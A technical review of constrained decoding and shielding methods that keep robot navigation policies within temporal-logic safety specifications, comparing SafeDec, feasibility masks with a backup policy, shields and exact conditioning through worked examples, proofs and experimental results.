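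Kapoor and colleagues prove by induction that trajectories produced by hard masking satisfy the specification if the dynamics model is exact. If the trajectory has complied so far, and the decoder permits only actions whose predicted result also complies, then the trajectory still complies after the next step. The proof assumes that a permitted action exists at every step. The turn actions guarantee this for rules about places, but a drone flying at speed would need to predict further ahead even to stay out of a room.

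The unicycle model also treats the robot as a point. The robot's centre can be 5 centimetres outside the bedroom while part of its body is inside, so the operator has to extend the forbidden zone beyond the bedroom by at least half the robot's width. Evaluating the formula with STLCG++, a software library that computes STL robustness for many signals in parallel, adds about 10 microseconds per step.

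### Blocking a move or making it less likely

SafeDec comes in two variants. Hard constrained decoding masks every action with a predicted violation. Robustness constrained decoding, the soft variant, reweights the actions instead. It computes the robustness of the predicted next state for each action and adds a bonus to the logit:

new logit = old logit + β · exp(α · robustness)

The parameter α controls how quickly the bonus grows with robustness, and β scales the bonus as a whole. For example, suppose a policy has two actions with logits of 2 and 1, so that it chooses the first with probability 0.73. The first action would violate the rule, with a robustness of −0.5, and the second would satisfy it, with a robustness of 0.5. If α is 1 and β is 2, the new logits are:

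- first action: 2 + 2 · exp(−0.5) = 2 + 1.21 = 3.21
- second action: 1 + 2 · exp(0.5) = 1 + 3.30 = 4.30

The first action's probability falls from 0.73 to 0.25. It stays above zero because the formula gives every action a positive bonus, with a smaller one for actions that violate the requirement. Kapoor and colleagues chose this to allow for errors in the dynamics model.

The effect depends on how confident the policy is. If the first action's logit had been 5 above the second's instead of 1, the same bonuses would have lowered its probability only from 0.99 to 0.95.

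The effect of reweighting also depends on the scale of the robustness values. If robustness is a distance in metres, the values for the available moves can't differ by a full unit as in the example, because no move is longer than 0.2 metres. At the bedroom boundary, the forward step has a robustness of −0.05 and a turn has 0.15. With α at 1 and β at 2, the odds of stepping forward rather than turning fall only by a factor of about 1.5. A β of 10 reduces them by a factor of about 8, and a β of 25 by about 190.

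Far from the boundary, the exponential has the opposite problem. If the robot is 3 metres from the bedroom and a forward step would bring it to 2.8 metres, the formula with β at 2 makes turning about 1,450 times more favourable relative to stepping forward, although neither move is close to breaking the rule. Kapoor and colleagues describe the reweighting in their conference summary as a response to a predicted violation, which would avoid this effect. The paper's text doesn't give the values of α and β used in the main experiments.

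### Compliance and task success in simulated houses

Kapoor and colleagues tested both variants in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished homes, on tasks such as finding an object or a room. They used three policies. SPOC learned by imitating shortest paths, PoliFormer learned by trial and error, and FLaRe is SPOC with further training by trial and error. Each combination of policy, rule and decoder ran for 200 episodes in procedurally generated houses.

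The four specifications included a rule to avoid randomly placed zones of one square metre, a geofence that confined the robot to randomly selected rooms, and an ordering rule that kept it out of a region until something else had happened. The two main measures were the share of episodes that satisfied the specification and the share in which the robot completed its task.

The researchers compared their variants with the unconstrained policy and with a fallback filter based on the Simplex architecture, in which a simple backup controller takes over whenever a monitor predicts that the main controller will act unsafely. Here the backup turns the robot left or right on the spot. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a one-step geometric collision check as the common baseline in industry, so the comparison is realistic.

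The results for the forbidden zones and the geofence are below. Each cell gives the percentage of episodes that satisfied the rule, followed by the percentage in which the robot completed its task.

| Rule and policy | Unconstrained | Fallback filter | Hard mask | Soft variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zones, SPOC | 72.0 / 82.5 | 100 / 72.0 | 100 / 72.5 | 93.0 / 76.0 |
| Zones, FLaRe | 75.5 / 82.0 | 100 / 78.5 | 100 / 81.0 | 83.0 / 82.5 |
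| Zones, PoliFormer | 77.0 / 82.5 | 100 / 75.5 | 100 / 78.5 | 87.5 / 83.5 |
| Geofence, SPOC | 78.0 / 81.5 | 100 / 72.0 | 100 / 76.5 | 95.5 / 80.0 |
| Geofence, FLaRe | 68.0 / 81.0 | 100 / 66.5 | 100 / 67.5 | 80.0 / 71.5 |
| Geofence, PoliFormer | 73.0 / 81.5 | 100 / 67.5 | 100 / 72.5 | 85.5 / 77.5 |

The hard mask and the filter both achieved full compliance, as expected when the simulator behaves as the dynamics model predicts. The drop in task success varied widely. Under the hard mask, FLaRe's success rate fell by 1 percentage point with the forbidden zones and by 13.5 points with the geofence.

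These losses come from a minority of episodes. Masking has the same effect as redrawing whenever the policy draws a forbidden action, so it changes nothing in an episode where the policy never draws one. The unconstrained policies broke the rules in 22 to 32 percent of episodes, and masking could change the outcome only in those. For SPOC with forbidden zones, the mask affected about 28 percent of episodes and lowered task success by 10 percentage points. Sampling error aside, more than a third of the affected episodes went from success to failure.

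Some of this loss may be unavoidable. A geofence drawn at random could exclude every room that contains the target, and then no decoder can both obey the rule and finish the task. Yüksel and Aksaray avoided this in one of their own tests by placing an alarm clock in each of two rooms and using rules that each closed only one of them.

The soft variant completed more tasks than the hard mask in all six combinations, but many violations remained. It prevented about 80 percent of SPOC's geofence violations but only about 30 percent of FLaRe's forbidden-zone violations. Kapoor and colleagues summarize its task success as within 0.5 to 6.5 points of the original policy's, but their results for FLaRe with the geofence show a loss of 9.5 points. In that combination, the robot still left the permitted rooms in one episode out of five.

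Kapoor and colleagues also varied β. For PoliFormer, compliance and task success both rose until β reached 10, after which compliance kept rising and task success fell. For FLaRe, a larger β improved compliance and reduced task success throughout. An operator therefore has to tune β for each policy, and possibly again for each rule, since the scale of the robustness values depends on how the operator writes the rule.

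### How much the mask gains over a simple filter

Kapoor and colleagues argue that replacing an action after the policy has chosen it distorts the policy's behaviour, while constraining the choice itself preserves that behaviour. Comparing the hard mask with the fallback filter tests this argument, because both block exactly the same moves and differ only in what the robot does instead.

The mask had higher task success in all twelve combinations of policy and specification. Its advantage ranged from 0.5 to 5 percentage points, with a mean of 2.8, although the paper's text gives the range as 0.5 to 3. With 200 episodes per combination and success rates around 75 percent, the standard error of a difference between two independent samples is a little over 4 points, so no single advantage is reliable on its own. The consistent direction is better evidence. If the two methods were equally good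 and the comparisons were independent, the same method would come out ahead in all twelve only about once in 2,000 times. The comparisons aren't fully independent because they share three policies, but the mask probably has a real, small advantage.

The advantage also applies only to episodes in which the policy proposes a forbidden move. PoliFormer with the geofence proposed one in about 27 percent of episodes, so the mask's 5-point advantage across all episodes amounts to nearly one in five of those.

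The difference is probably small partly because these robots have few alternatives. When the decoder forbids a forward step, the only navigation moves left are a step back and four turns. The filter also turns the robot, so the two methods often differ only in the direction or size of the turn. These policies also observe again after every move, so they can recover from a poor substitute. The difference could be larger for an arm that executes whole action chunks, but the navigation results don't test this.

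### When the dynamics model is wrong

Compliance is guaranteed only if the dynamics model is exact. To test how much this matters, Kapoor and colleagues added random errors of 0.01 metres in position and 1 degree in heading to each step. The share of episodes that satisfied the rules fell only slightly for all three policies, under both the hard and soft variants.

These errors are small compared with most of the robot's moves. They are 5 percent of a forward step and 3.3 percent of a 30-degree turn, but a sixth of a 6-degree turn. An error of 1 degree shifts the end of a 20-centimetre step by about 3.5 millimetres. A wrong prediction can therefore change the result of the decoder's check only if the step would end within a few centimetres of a boundary. An operator can allow for this by requiring a robustness of, say, 0.03 instead of zero, which slightly narrows the passages the robot can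 use.

The errors also stay small only if the robot measures its position after every step. If it calculated its position from its predicted moves, the errors would accumulate, because each heading error sends every later step in a slightly wrong direction. After 100 forward steps, the heading would typically be off by about 10 degrees and the position by about 2 metres. Kapoor and colleagues list accurate localization among the method's assumptions. The noise test does not cover faulty position estimates or systematic errors, such as wheels that always slip on carpet.

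An error that leaves the robot where it is does not break these rules. If a chair blocks a forward step, the robot stays in a place that the decoder has already approved. An error that carries the robot across a boundary is more serious, because the mask may then permit few actions or none. Suppose the robot is facing into the bedroom and has ended up 5 centimetres inside it. If the decoder checks only the next state, it forbids the forward step and all the turns, because they would leave the robot in the bedroom, and it permits only a step back. If the robot is 30 centimetres inside, no single move gets it out, so the mask excludes every action and the softmax has nothing to rescale.

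In Yüksel and Aksaray's method, a second controller, built only to satisfy the specification, takes over when no permitted action remains. The soft variant of SafeDec avoids the problem because it never excludes an action, and near the boundary it favours moves that lead out of the room. Never excluding an action also helps it tolerate a faulty model, but lets it break rules when the model is correct.

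### Decoding on top of a policy trained for safety

Another way to make a robot safer is to change the policy itself. SafeVLA, a training method from 2025, fine-tunes a policy to maximise reward while keeping the expected total cost of unsafe behaviour within a set limit. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeVLA as combining this objective with procedures for defining safety conditions, provoking unsafe behaviour and expressing it as costs. SafeVLA's benchmark, Safety-CHORES, contains hazards such as blind spots, dangerous equipment and fragile objects.

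A budget for expected cost limits the average across episodes, not the cost of any one episode. If nine episodes have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 10, the average is 1, the same as if every episode had a cost of 1. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) criticizes the method for this reason, and because weighing reward against cost throughout training can make a policy too cautious. Kapoor and colleagues object that a policy trained this way can't adapt to a new rule after training. A decoder can enforce a new geofence as soon as someone specifies it.

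Training has an advantage over constrained decoding when nobody can write the rule down. A decoder can keep a robot out of a rectangle on a map, but a blind spot depends on the furniture, the doors and the robot's line of sight, and a policy may learn to recognize one from its camera images. The two approaches can also work together. Kapoor and colleagues added SafeDec to two policies trained with safe reinforcement learning, and they report in their summary a substantially lower safety cost for both. The effect on task success was less consistent. In one row of the results, the soft variant completed the task less often than the hard mask, contrary to the usual argument that leniency preserves success. With only one row, this could be chance, or it could be because the soft variant's bonus makes moves with a larger safety margin more likely even when the task requires the robot to approach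 something.

Safety cost has to be read together with task success, because a robot that stops early has less time to do damage. Nguyen and colleagues show an episode in which a robot had to find an apple. The unconstrained policy failed with a cost of 23. A decoder that weighed the policy's action probabilities against the predicted safety margin of the next move, which they also call RCD, ended the episode early with a cost of 3. Their own method, which is meant to account for whether the robot can still finish safely, reached the apple with a cost of 11. They selected this episode to illustrate their argument, so it doesn't show how often early endings occur.

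SafeVLA is also no longer the strongest trained policy for such a comparison. Tayal and Nambi trained policies using a learned estimate of whether the robot can still stay safe from its current situation. If the estimate indicates that it can, the policy learns only from task reward. Otherwise, it learns only to regain safety. Across five environments, two of them from Safety-CHORES, this method reduced the cumulative safety cost by an average of 57 percent compared with SafeVLA and raised the task success rate by 0.13. The resulting policy runs without a decoder or filter, but has no formal guarantee.

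### Whether SafeDec generates actions or only restricts them

Kapoor and colleagues claim that their method is useful for "conditional action generation" as well as for filtering. Their experiments support this claim better under some readings of the quoted phrase than others.

The claim is correct in the narrowest sense. The decoder changes the probabilities before an action is drawn, so each action comes from a distribution conditioned on the next state being permitted. But a filter that redraws after each forbidden action produces the same distribution. Hard masking also doesn't sample from the ideal distribution over whole sequences that Kapoor and colleagues define, for the same reason as in the corridor example.

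The phrase could also mean that a constraint leads the robot to do something it wouldn't otherwise have done. In a video on the *Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models* (2025) project page, a geofence keeps the robot out of a room. The robot finds another route, explores other rooms and eventually reaches the apple it was looking for. The constraint didn't specify the new route. The decoder only blocked the room, and the policy kept searching as it had learned to do. With the fallback filter, which chooses substitute actions without using the policy, the robot still completed 66.5 to 78.5 percent of the tasks with the forbidden zones and the geofence. Finding a way around an obstacle therefore doesn't require a constraint on the policy's probabilities.

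The strongest meaning would be that the operator can require an event and the decoder makes it happen. Kapoor and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because none of their four specifications requires the robot to do anything. Even the ordering rule is satisfied if the robot never enters the restricted region. A robot that started in a permitted place and turned on the spot until time ran out would have had a perfect compliance score. The success rates show that the robots did much more than that, but the task they accomplished came from their instructions, not from the specifications. Yüksel and Aksaray's stove rule is stricter, since it fails unless the robot checks the stove within 150 steps.

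Yüksel and Aksaray attribute this limit to the one-step prediction, which can show that the next state is forbidden but not whether a charger is still within reach. The soft variant also gives the robot too little incentive to approach the charger. With α at 1, β at 2 and robustness in metres, a step that brings the robot from 5 to 4.8 metres from the docking range raises the logit by only about 0.003.

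## Looking ahead so that a required event happens in time

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor divided into cells and has to reach its charger, six cells to the left, by step 10. At every step, the base policy moves right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, because the object in the robot's instruction is probably on the right. A decoder that checks only the next state permits both moves for the first nine steps. By then the robot is on average about 13 cells from the charger, and the decoder detects only at this point that both moves lead to a violation.

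The deadline became impossible to meet much earlier. The slack is the number of steps left minus the number of cells to the charger, and it starts at 4. A move left uses one step and shortens the distance by one cell, so the slack stays the same. A move right uses one step and adds a cell, so the slack falls by 2. The robot can therefore make at most two moves right. After a third, it will miss the deadline even if it turns back at once. The base policy begins with three moves right in 73 percent of runs, and a one-step check would permit all three.

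### Testing each action with a second policy

Yüksel and Aksaray solve this problem by adding a second policy, built only to satisfy the specification. In the corridor, it can simply move left every time. Before each move, the decoder uses it to test every action the robot could take:

1. The dynamics model predicts where the action would take the robot.
2. From there, the decoder simulates the second policy until the specification's time window closes.
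3. It joins the simulated path to the path the robot has already taken and computes the robustness of the whole.
4. If the robustness is positive, the action is permitted.

A permitted action has a feasible continuation, which is a known way of meeting the requirement after taking it. The decoder masks the other actions, samples one of the permitted ones according to the base policy's probabilities, and repeats the test at the next step. The robot doesn't have to follow the simulated continuation. In the corridor, the most likely run looks like this:

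| Steps taken | Cells to charger | Steps left | Slack | Permitted moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 4 | left, right |
| 1 (right) | 7 | 9 | 2 | left, right |
| 2 (right) | 8 | 8 | 0 | left |
| 3 (left) | 7 | 7 | 0 | left |
| 9 (left) | 1 | 1 | 0 | left |
| 10 (left) | 0 | 0 | 0 | requirement met |

The constraint changes nothing for the first two steps. For the next eight, it allows only a left move, to which the base policy assigns a low probability. Without the constraint, the base policy would produce eight left moves in a row once in 100 million attempts.

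The robot moves right on its first two steps in 81 percent of runs. In the others, it moves left at least once and uses up its spare steps later. The chance that it reaches the charger before step 10 is less than two in a million. With this kind of mask, the robot meets the deadline, but when the base policy prefers the other direction, it arrives at the last possible moment.

The test requires more computation than a one-step check. With six navigation moves and a window of 180 steps, the decoder simulates up to 1,080 steps before the first move, and fewer as the remaining window shrinks. It runs the second policy at each simulated step, but still runs the large base policy only once per real step.

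### The smallest change at each step

As mentioned earlier, masking changes the base policy's distribution as little as possible, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To see why, let S be the set of permitted actions, π the base policy's distribution and Z the total probability that π gives to S. The masked distribution is π*(a) = π(a) / Z for actions in S and 0 for all others. For any distribution q that uses only permitted actions,

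D(q‖π) = Σ q(a) ln[q(a) / π(a)] = Σ q(a) ln[q(a) / π*(a)] + ln(1/Z),

because π(a) equals Z times π*(a) for every permitted action. The sum on the right is the divergence of q from π*. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The term ln(1/Z) doesn't depend on q. The total is therefore smallest when q equals π*, and the remaining divergence, ln(1/Z), is the price of the constraint at that step. In the corridor, this price is zero while both moves are permitted and ln 10, about 2.30, at each of the eight forced moves.

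Yüksel and Aksaray derive the mask from a more general problem. They use Lagrange multipliers to find the smallest change to the action probabilities such that the chosen action has a feasible continuation with probability at least δ. The solution multiplies the probability of every permitted action by the same factor and rescales. As δ approaches 1, the factor grows without limit and the result becomes the mask.

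They set δ to 1. A lower value would be a form of reweighting with a known error rate at each step, but the errors accumulate. Once the corridor robot had no slack left, one wrong move would make it miss the deadline. With δ at 0.95, it would move left with probability 0.95 at each step and complete all eight moves in only 66 percent of runs.

The divergence is minimal at each step separately, not over the whole sequence of moves.

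### Why the requirement is always met

Yüksel and Aksaray prove that the robot's path always satisfies the specification under two assumptions:

- The robot moves exactly as the dynamics model predicts.
- The second policy, starting from the robot's initial position, would satisfy the specification.

The proof shows step by step that the decoder never runs out of permitted actions. At the start, the action the second policy would take is permitted. Whichever permitted action the decoder samples, it has already simulated the second policy finishing from the resulting state, and the robot reaches that state by the first assumption. The second policy's next action is then permitted too, because it is the first move of that simulated continuation. When the time window closes, nothing is left to simulate, and the path that passed the test is the path the robot has taken.

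The argument also requires the second policy to be deterministic, because a policy that chose actions at random might act differently in reality than in the simulation. Yüksel and Aksaray make it deterministic by having it always take the action it rates highest.

If the base policy ends its task before the robot has satisfied the specification, the second policy takes over and completes the rest. If the robot satisfies the specification first, the base policy continues without constraint.

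The second policy doesn't have to be optimal, but a worse one restricts the robot more, because the test excludes any action after which that policy would fail, even if a better one could succeed. In the corridor, a second policy that needed eight steps to cover the six cells would leave the robot two steps of slack at the start instead of four.

### Alarm clocks, a stove and a laptop

Yüksel and Aksaray first demonstrated the method with FLaRe in a simulated house. The instruction was always "find an alarm clock", and the house had one in the bedroom and one in the bathroom. Without a constraint, the robot drove straight to the bedroom and found the clock there.

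The first specification required the robot to reach the charger within 150 steps, stay docked for ten more and keep out of the bedroom. The robot drove to the charger, stayed for the required time and then found the clock in the bathroom. The second specification barred the robot from the bathroom instead of the bedroom and required it to check the stove before docking. The stove counted as checked only when the robot stood at the kitchen counter facing the stove. The robot did so, then docked, and later found the clock in the bedroom.

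These are single runs, but they go beyond what Kapoor and colleagues tested. The instruction mentions neither a charger nor a stove, so both visits result from the specification alone. This is conditional action generation in the strongest sense discussed above.

A larger experiment used all three household policies. The instruction was to find a laptop, and the specification required the robot to visit three regions within 180 steps, in any order, while avoiding two others. Yüksel and Aksaray trained the second policy in two ways, funnel-based reward shaping and TGPO, and ran each combination 200 times. The constrained policies satisfied the specification in every run, and the unmodified ones in none. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot also found the laptop.

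| Base policy | Unmodified | Constrained, funnel-based second policy | Constrained, TGPO second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5 | 71.5 | 59.0 |
| PoliFormer | 100 | 97.5 | 85.0 |
| FLaRe | 100 | 99.0 | 95.5 |

All 1,200 constrained runs complied with the specification, as the proof predicts when the model of the robot is right. The decoder made its predictions on a two-dimensional map of walls and large furniture, so the result also suggests that this map was accurate enough for the simulated house. It is little evidence about other houses, since all the runs in this experiment used the same layout, instruction and specification.

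Performance on the instructed task fell by between 1 percentage point (FLaRe) and 22.5 (SPOC). Yüksel and Aksaray attribute the difference to training. SPOC learned only by imitation, and such policies are known to struggle in situations their demonstrations didn't cover. A detour to three unrelated regions puts the robot in many such situations. The results for FLaRe, which is SPOC with further training, support this explanation. But FLaRe was also the better policy to begin with, which may be why the detour affected it less.

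The losses are moderate considering that the constraint affected every run. In Kapoor and colleagues' test with forbidden zones, SPOC lost about as much as it did here with the funnel-based second policy, although the mask could have changed only about 28 percent of its episodes. The losses here may be moderate partly because the specification applied for 180 steps but a run could last 500, which left the robot 320 steps to look for the laptop without any constraint. Losses would probably be larger on a task with a tighter time limit.

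### Where the route comes from

The base policy can recognize a laptop in a camera image and has learned where to look for one. The second policy works from a map on which the charger, the stove or the three regions are already marked, so it could not look for a laptop whose position is unknown. For the same reason, the method can't enforce a specification such as "find a mug within 60 steps".

In their experiments, Yüksel and Aksaray had to train the second policy separately for the given map and specification. One of the two training methods they used was *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025), which splits a formula into events that must happen and conditions that must hold, then assigns a time to each event. A schedule for the three regions might be step 40 for the first, step 95 for the second and step 150 for the third. With the times fixed, the task becomes a series of ordinary trips, and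 the policy can receive a reward for getting closer to its current destination instead of a single reward at the end. After training, TGPO samples several schedules and uses a learned estimate of success to select the most promising one.

The other method shapes the reward with a funnel, a bound that tightens exponentially over time, so that the policy learns to make progress before the deadline (Saxena, Gorantla and Jagtap, 2022, *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*).

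SPOC and PoliFormer each found the laptop 12.5 percentage points less often with TGPO than with the funnel-based policy, a larger difference than chance would explain in 200 runs. Yüksel and Aksaray suggest that TGPO recovers from fewer situations and that the decoder therefore permits fewer actions. A policy tied to a schedule might well cope badly with detours, but success rates alone can't confirm this explanation. Counting the permitted actions at each step would test it directly.

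An operator doesn't have to train the second policy, because the method works with anything that satisfies the specification. An ordinary route planner might be enough to reach a charger on a known map. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) uses control barrier functions. These formulas define a set of states and a condition on the controls that keeps the robot inside that set. If the set shrinks over time towards the charger, the robot arrives by the deadline. In the corridor, the set at step t would contain the cells within 10 − t cells of the charger, which are the cells where the slack is at least zero. Such formulas are fast to evaluate, but they usually assume a particular form of dynamics, and engineers have to construct them by hand for each type of requirement.

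If a controller can already drive the robot to the charger, a simpler method could run this second policy until the robot has satisfied the specification, then switch to the base policy. In the corridor, the robot would move left six times and have four steps left for its search. This method would also meet every deadline that the second policy can meet. Sampling among permitted actions should do better when the object is close by or on the way, because the robot can then find it before or during the trip. Yüksel and Aksaray compare their method only with the unmodified policies, so their results don't show how large this advantage is.

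### Shields and required events

The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues also look ahead, and one of their examples shows that a prohibition can force an action. A water tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while a valve is open. After opening or closing the valve, the controller must leave it that way for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6. When the water is low, the shield forces the valve open. The rule only forbids an empty tank, but the tank can drain by itself, so the controller has to fill it to obey the rule. A robot's battery also drains by itself, so a rule that it must never run flat requires the robot to reach a charger in time.

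For the corridor, the safe states that Alshiekh and colleagues compute in advance would be all combinations of position and time with a slack of at least zero, and they would give the same mask as the second policy. For a house, the table of these states becomes large. A floor of 10 by 10 metres divided into 20-centimetre squares has 2,500 positions. With 60 headings, 180 time steps and eight possible records of which of the three regions the robot has visited, the table has 216 million entries, and a different room layout needs a new table. But a complete table can permit every action from which success is still possible, not just those from which one particular policy succeeds.

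*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) avoids the table by simulating a backup policy from the current state only. Its example is a walking robot that should run as fast as possible without falling over. The learned policy makes the robot run, and the backup policy can bring it to a safe stop. Before each action, the shield simulates whether the backup policy could still stop the robot safely afterwards. If not, the backup policy acts instead, and the learned policy resumes as soon as it is safe. The safety proof uses the same step-by-step argument and again requires known, deterministic dynamics. Yüksel and Aksaray test whether the specification can still be satisfied, rather than whether the robot can still stop safely. They also test all the actions, so that they can use the base policy's probabilities to choose the substitute.

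Both approaches intervene only when an action would make success impossible. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak et al., 2025) intervenes earlier and more gently. Its shield enforces requirements that something happen eventually or repeatedly, without a deadline. It counts how often the robot could have taken an action that makes progress but didn't, multiplies that count by a strength γ, and adds the result to the action's probability before rescaling the probabilities.

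Suppose a robot turns towards its charger with probability 0.1 each time it passes a junction. After ten passes without a turn, the probability of turning rises to 0.55 if γ is 0.1, but only to 0.18 if γ is 0.01. The shield also removes any action whose probability has fallen to a set threshold. If the threshold and γ are both 0.1, the robot has to turn after 80 passes without a turn.

Anand and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a small enough γ keeps the policy's reward as close as desired to its reward without the shield. The operator can also raise γ while the robot is running, for instance when its battery is nearly empty. But the bound limits the number of missed opportunities and doesn't guarantee arrival by step 60.

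A requirement without a deadline is also easier to meet. Anand and colleagues note that most robots can retrace their path, so they can still reach the charger from any safe place. With a deadline, a robot can be in a safe place but have too little time left to reach the charger.

### When the robot falls behind

A dead end is a state from which no continuation satisfies the specification. The proof rules out dead ends only if every prediction is correct. If the mask lets the base policy use all the spare time before the deadline, even a small prediction error can lead to a dead end.

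Suppose the corridor robot has moved right twice and its wheels slip on the third move. It is still eight cells from the charger, with seven steps left. No action passes the test now, so the algorithm falls back on the second policy, which drives left and is one cell short of the charger at step 10. The time window then closes, and the base policy takes over again and moves away from the charger with probability 0.9. The operator of a robot with a low battery would presumably prefer a late arrival to none, but the specification covers only the first ten steps.

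A simple precaution is to set the deadline earlier than necessary. With a deadline of step 8, the slack starts at 2. The robot can move right once and then has to move left seven times, so it reaches the charger with two steps to spare but loses one step of its search.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Probabilistic Spatio-Temporal Constraints with Time Windows* (Lin, Koochakzadeh and colleagues, 2023) chooses the margin according to a required probability of success. The method starts with upper and lower bounds on how likely each action is to have each result. Working backwards from the deadline, it calculates the probability of success that the robot can still guarantee for every state and every number of steps left. It then removes any action that might lead to a state where this probability is below the required level. If this removes every action, the robot takes the one with the highest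 guaranteed probability.

In the corridor, suppose each move succeeds with probability 0.97 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. After one move right, the robot needs seven successful moves in nine attempts, which has probability 0.998. After two moves right, it needs eight in eight, which has probability 0.78. If the operator requires a probability of at least 0.9, the method permits the first move right and forbids the second.

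Lin and colleagues tested the method on a six-by-six grid, where a robot had to collect and deliver goods on schedule while gathering measurements elsewhere. The simplest version of the method can restrict the robot to the safest actions for a long time. In one example, the restriction lasted from step 4 until the robot had finished the whole delivery. A second version divides the task into stages, each with its own deadline and required probability, so the robot can return to its measurements between stages. With four stages, an overall probability of 0.9 requires a probability of about 0.974 for each stage.

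If nobody knows how likely an action is to fail, the robot can estimate this from experience. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a learned model that also gives the uncertainty of its predictions. Its shield accepts a state only if the probability that the backup policy fails to recover from it is at most a small chosen limit, so the safety guarantee is also probabilistic.

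Yüksel and Aksaray assume that the house doesn't change, and a margin for slipping wheels doesn't help if a door is closed. If someone shuts the only door to the charger and the map still shows it open, every simulated continuation passes through that door, and the decoder keeps permitting detours until the robot drives up to the door and stops.

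## Keeping the policy's own preferences: exact conditioning and its approximations

A feasibility mask makes the smallest possible change to the policy at each step, but over a whole run these changes can add up to more than is needed to meet the requirement. With ten steps to reach a charger six cells to its left, the corridor robot usually moves right twice under the mask and then left eight times. The unconstrained base policy reaches the charger in time in about 1.76 runs per million, and in more than half of those it goes straight there. Exact conditioning samples from these successful runs in the same proportions as the base policy produces them.

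### The rule for a single action

Let h(x) be the future-satisfaction probability after a history x. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of an action a, given that the run will end in success, is

P(a | x, success) = π(a | x) · h(x, a) / h(x).

The decoder multiplies the base policy's probability for an action by the chance of success after the action and divides by the chance before it. This is a Doob h-transform, where h is the chance of success. If the decoder applies the rule at every step of a run, the h after each action cancels the h before the next, leaving only the last h divided by the first. The last h is 1 for a successful run, and the first is Z, the total probability of all successful runs under the base policy. A successful run therefore has probability π(run) / Z, as exact conditioning requires.

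In the corridor, a program can compute h by working backwards from the deadline. The value is 1 at the charger and 0 anywhere else when no steps are left. For any other position and number of steps left, it is 0.1 times the value one cell to the left plus 0.9 times the value one cell to the right, both with one step fewer. The first move then looks like this:

| First move | Base policy | Successes per million runs after this move | Exact conditioning | Feasibility mask |
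|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1 | 16.1 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Right | 0.9 | 0.163 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

The base policy is 9 times as likely to move right as left, but success is about 99 times as likely after a left move as after a right one. The mask doesn't account for this second ratio because it treats every permitted action as equally likely to lead to success.

Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that masking agrees with exact conditioning at a given step only if h is the same for all permitted options. In their example, the only valid texts are "a" and "ba", and the model starts with "a" with probability 0.6 and "b" with probability 0.4. After "a" it stops, as required, with probability 0.1, and after "b" it writes the required "a" with probability 0.01. The mask leaves the probability of "b" at 0.4, while exact conditioning lowers it to about 0.06. They also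 show that the divergence of the masked distribution from the exact one at a single step is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest h to the smallest. For the robot's first move, this bound is ln 99 (about 4.6), and the actual divergence is 1.9.

### The cost over a whole run

Exact conditioning divides the probability of every successful run by Z. The ratio of new to old probability is therefore 1/Z for all of them, which makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base policy easy to calculate:

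D(Q‖π) = Σ Q(run) ln[Q(run) / π(run)] = ln(1/Z) = −ln Z.

For the corridor, this divergence is −ln(0.00000176), or about 13.3 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The proof that masking is optimal for a single action also applies to whole runs, so no other distribution over successful runs has a smaller divergence. The mask forces about 7.8 left moves on average, and each adds 2.30 nats, for a total of 17.9.

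The two methods send the robot to the charger at different times.

| Arrival | Number of possible runs | Exact conditioning | Feasibility mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 6 | 1 | 57% | 1 in a million |
| Step 8 | 6 | 31% | 1 in 2 million |
| Step 10 | 27 | 12% | nearly always |

Exact conditioning favours the direct route because every extra move right requires an extra move left, and each such pair multiplies the probability of the run by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A robot that follows the policy's preferences over whole runs therefore turns left at once, although the policy prefers to move right at every step.

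The simplest way to sample from the exact distribution is to let the base policy complete a run and, if the run fails, discard it and start again. This takes 1/Z attempts on average (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025, *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*). For the corridor, that is about 570,000 attempts.

Many prohibitions would require far fewer attempts and change the policy much less. SPOC, one of the household policies, stayed out of the forbidden zones in 72 percent of runs without any constraint, so redrawing whole runs would take 1.4 attempts on average, and the divergence would be only 0.33 nats. By contrast, in Yüksel and Aksaray's test with three required regions, none of the unmodified policies succeeded in 200 runs. Their success rates were probably below 1.5 percent, in which case redrawing would take an average of at least 67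 attempts, and possibly millions.

### Learning from failed attempts

In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation, called grammar-aligned decoding. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts like a mask, with h set to 1 for every permitted option. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), each new sample reveals some invalid beginnings, and ASAp subtracts their probability from its estimates of h. The estimates start too high and fall towards the true values.

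In the corridor, the first sample would probably consist of two right moves and eight left moves. At each of the eight left moves, the mask excluded a right move with probability 0.9, so the base policy succeeds after two right moves only once in 100 million attempts. This lowers the estimated chance of success after a single right move to about 0.1, while the estimate for an opening left move is still 1. Multiplying each opening move's probability under the base policy by its estimated chance of success gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for right and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for left. After one sample, the probability of opening with a left move has therefore risen from 0.10 to 0.53.

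The corridor is an easy case, since only 34 different runs succeed. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp must discover each error before excluding it, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with output length. The estimates can take thousands of samples to start converging.

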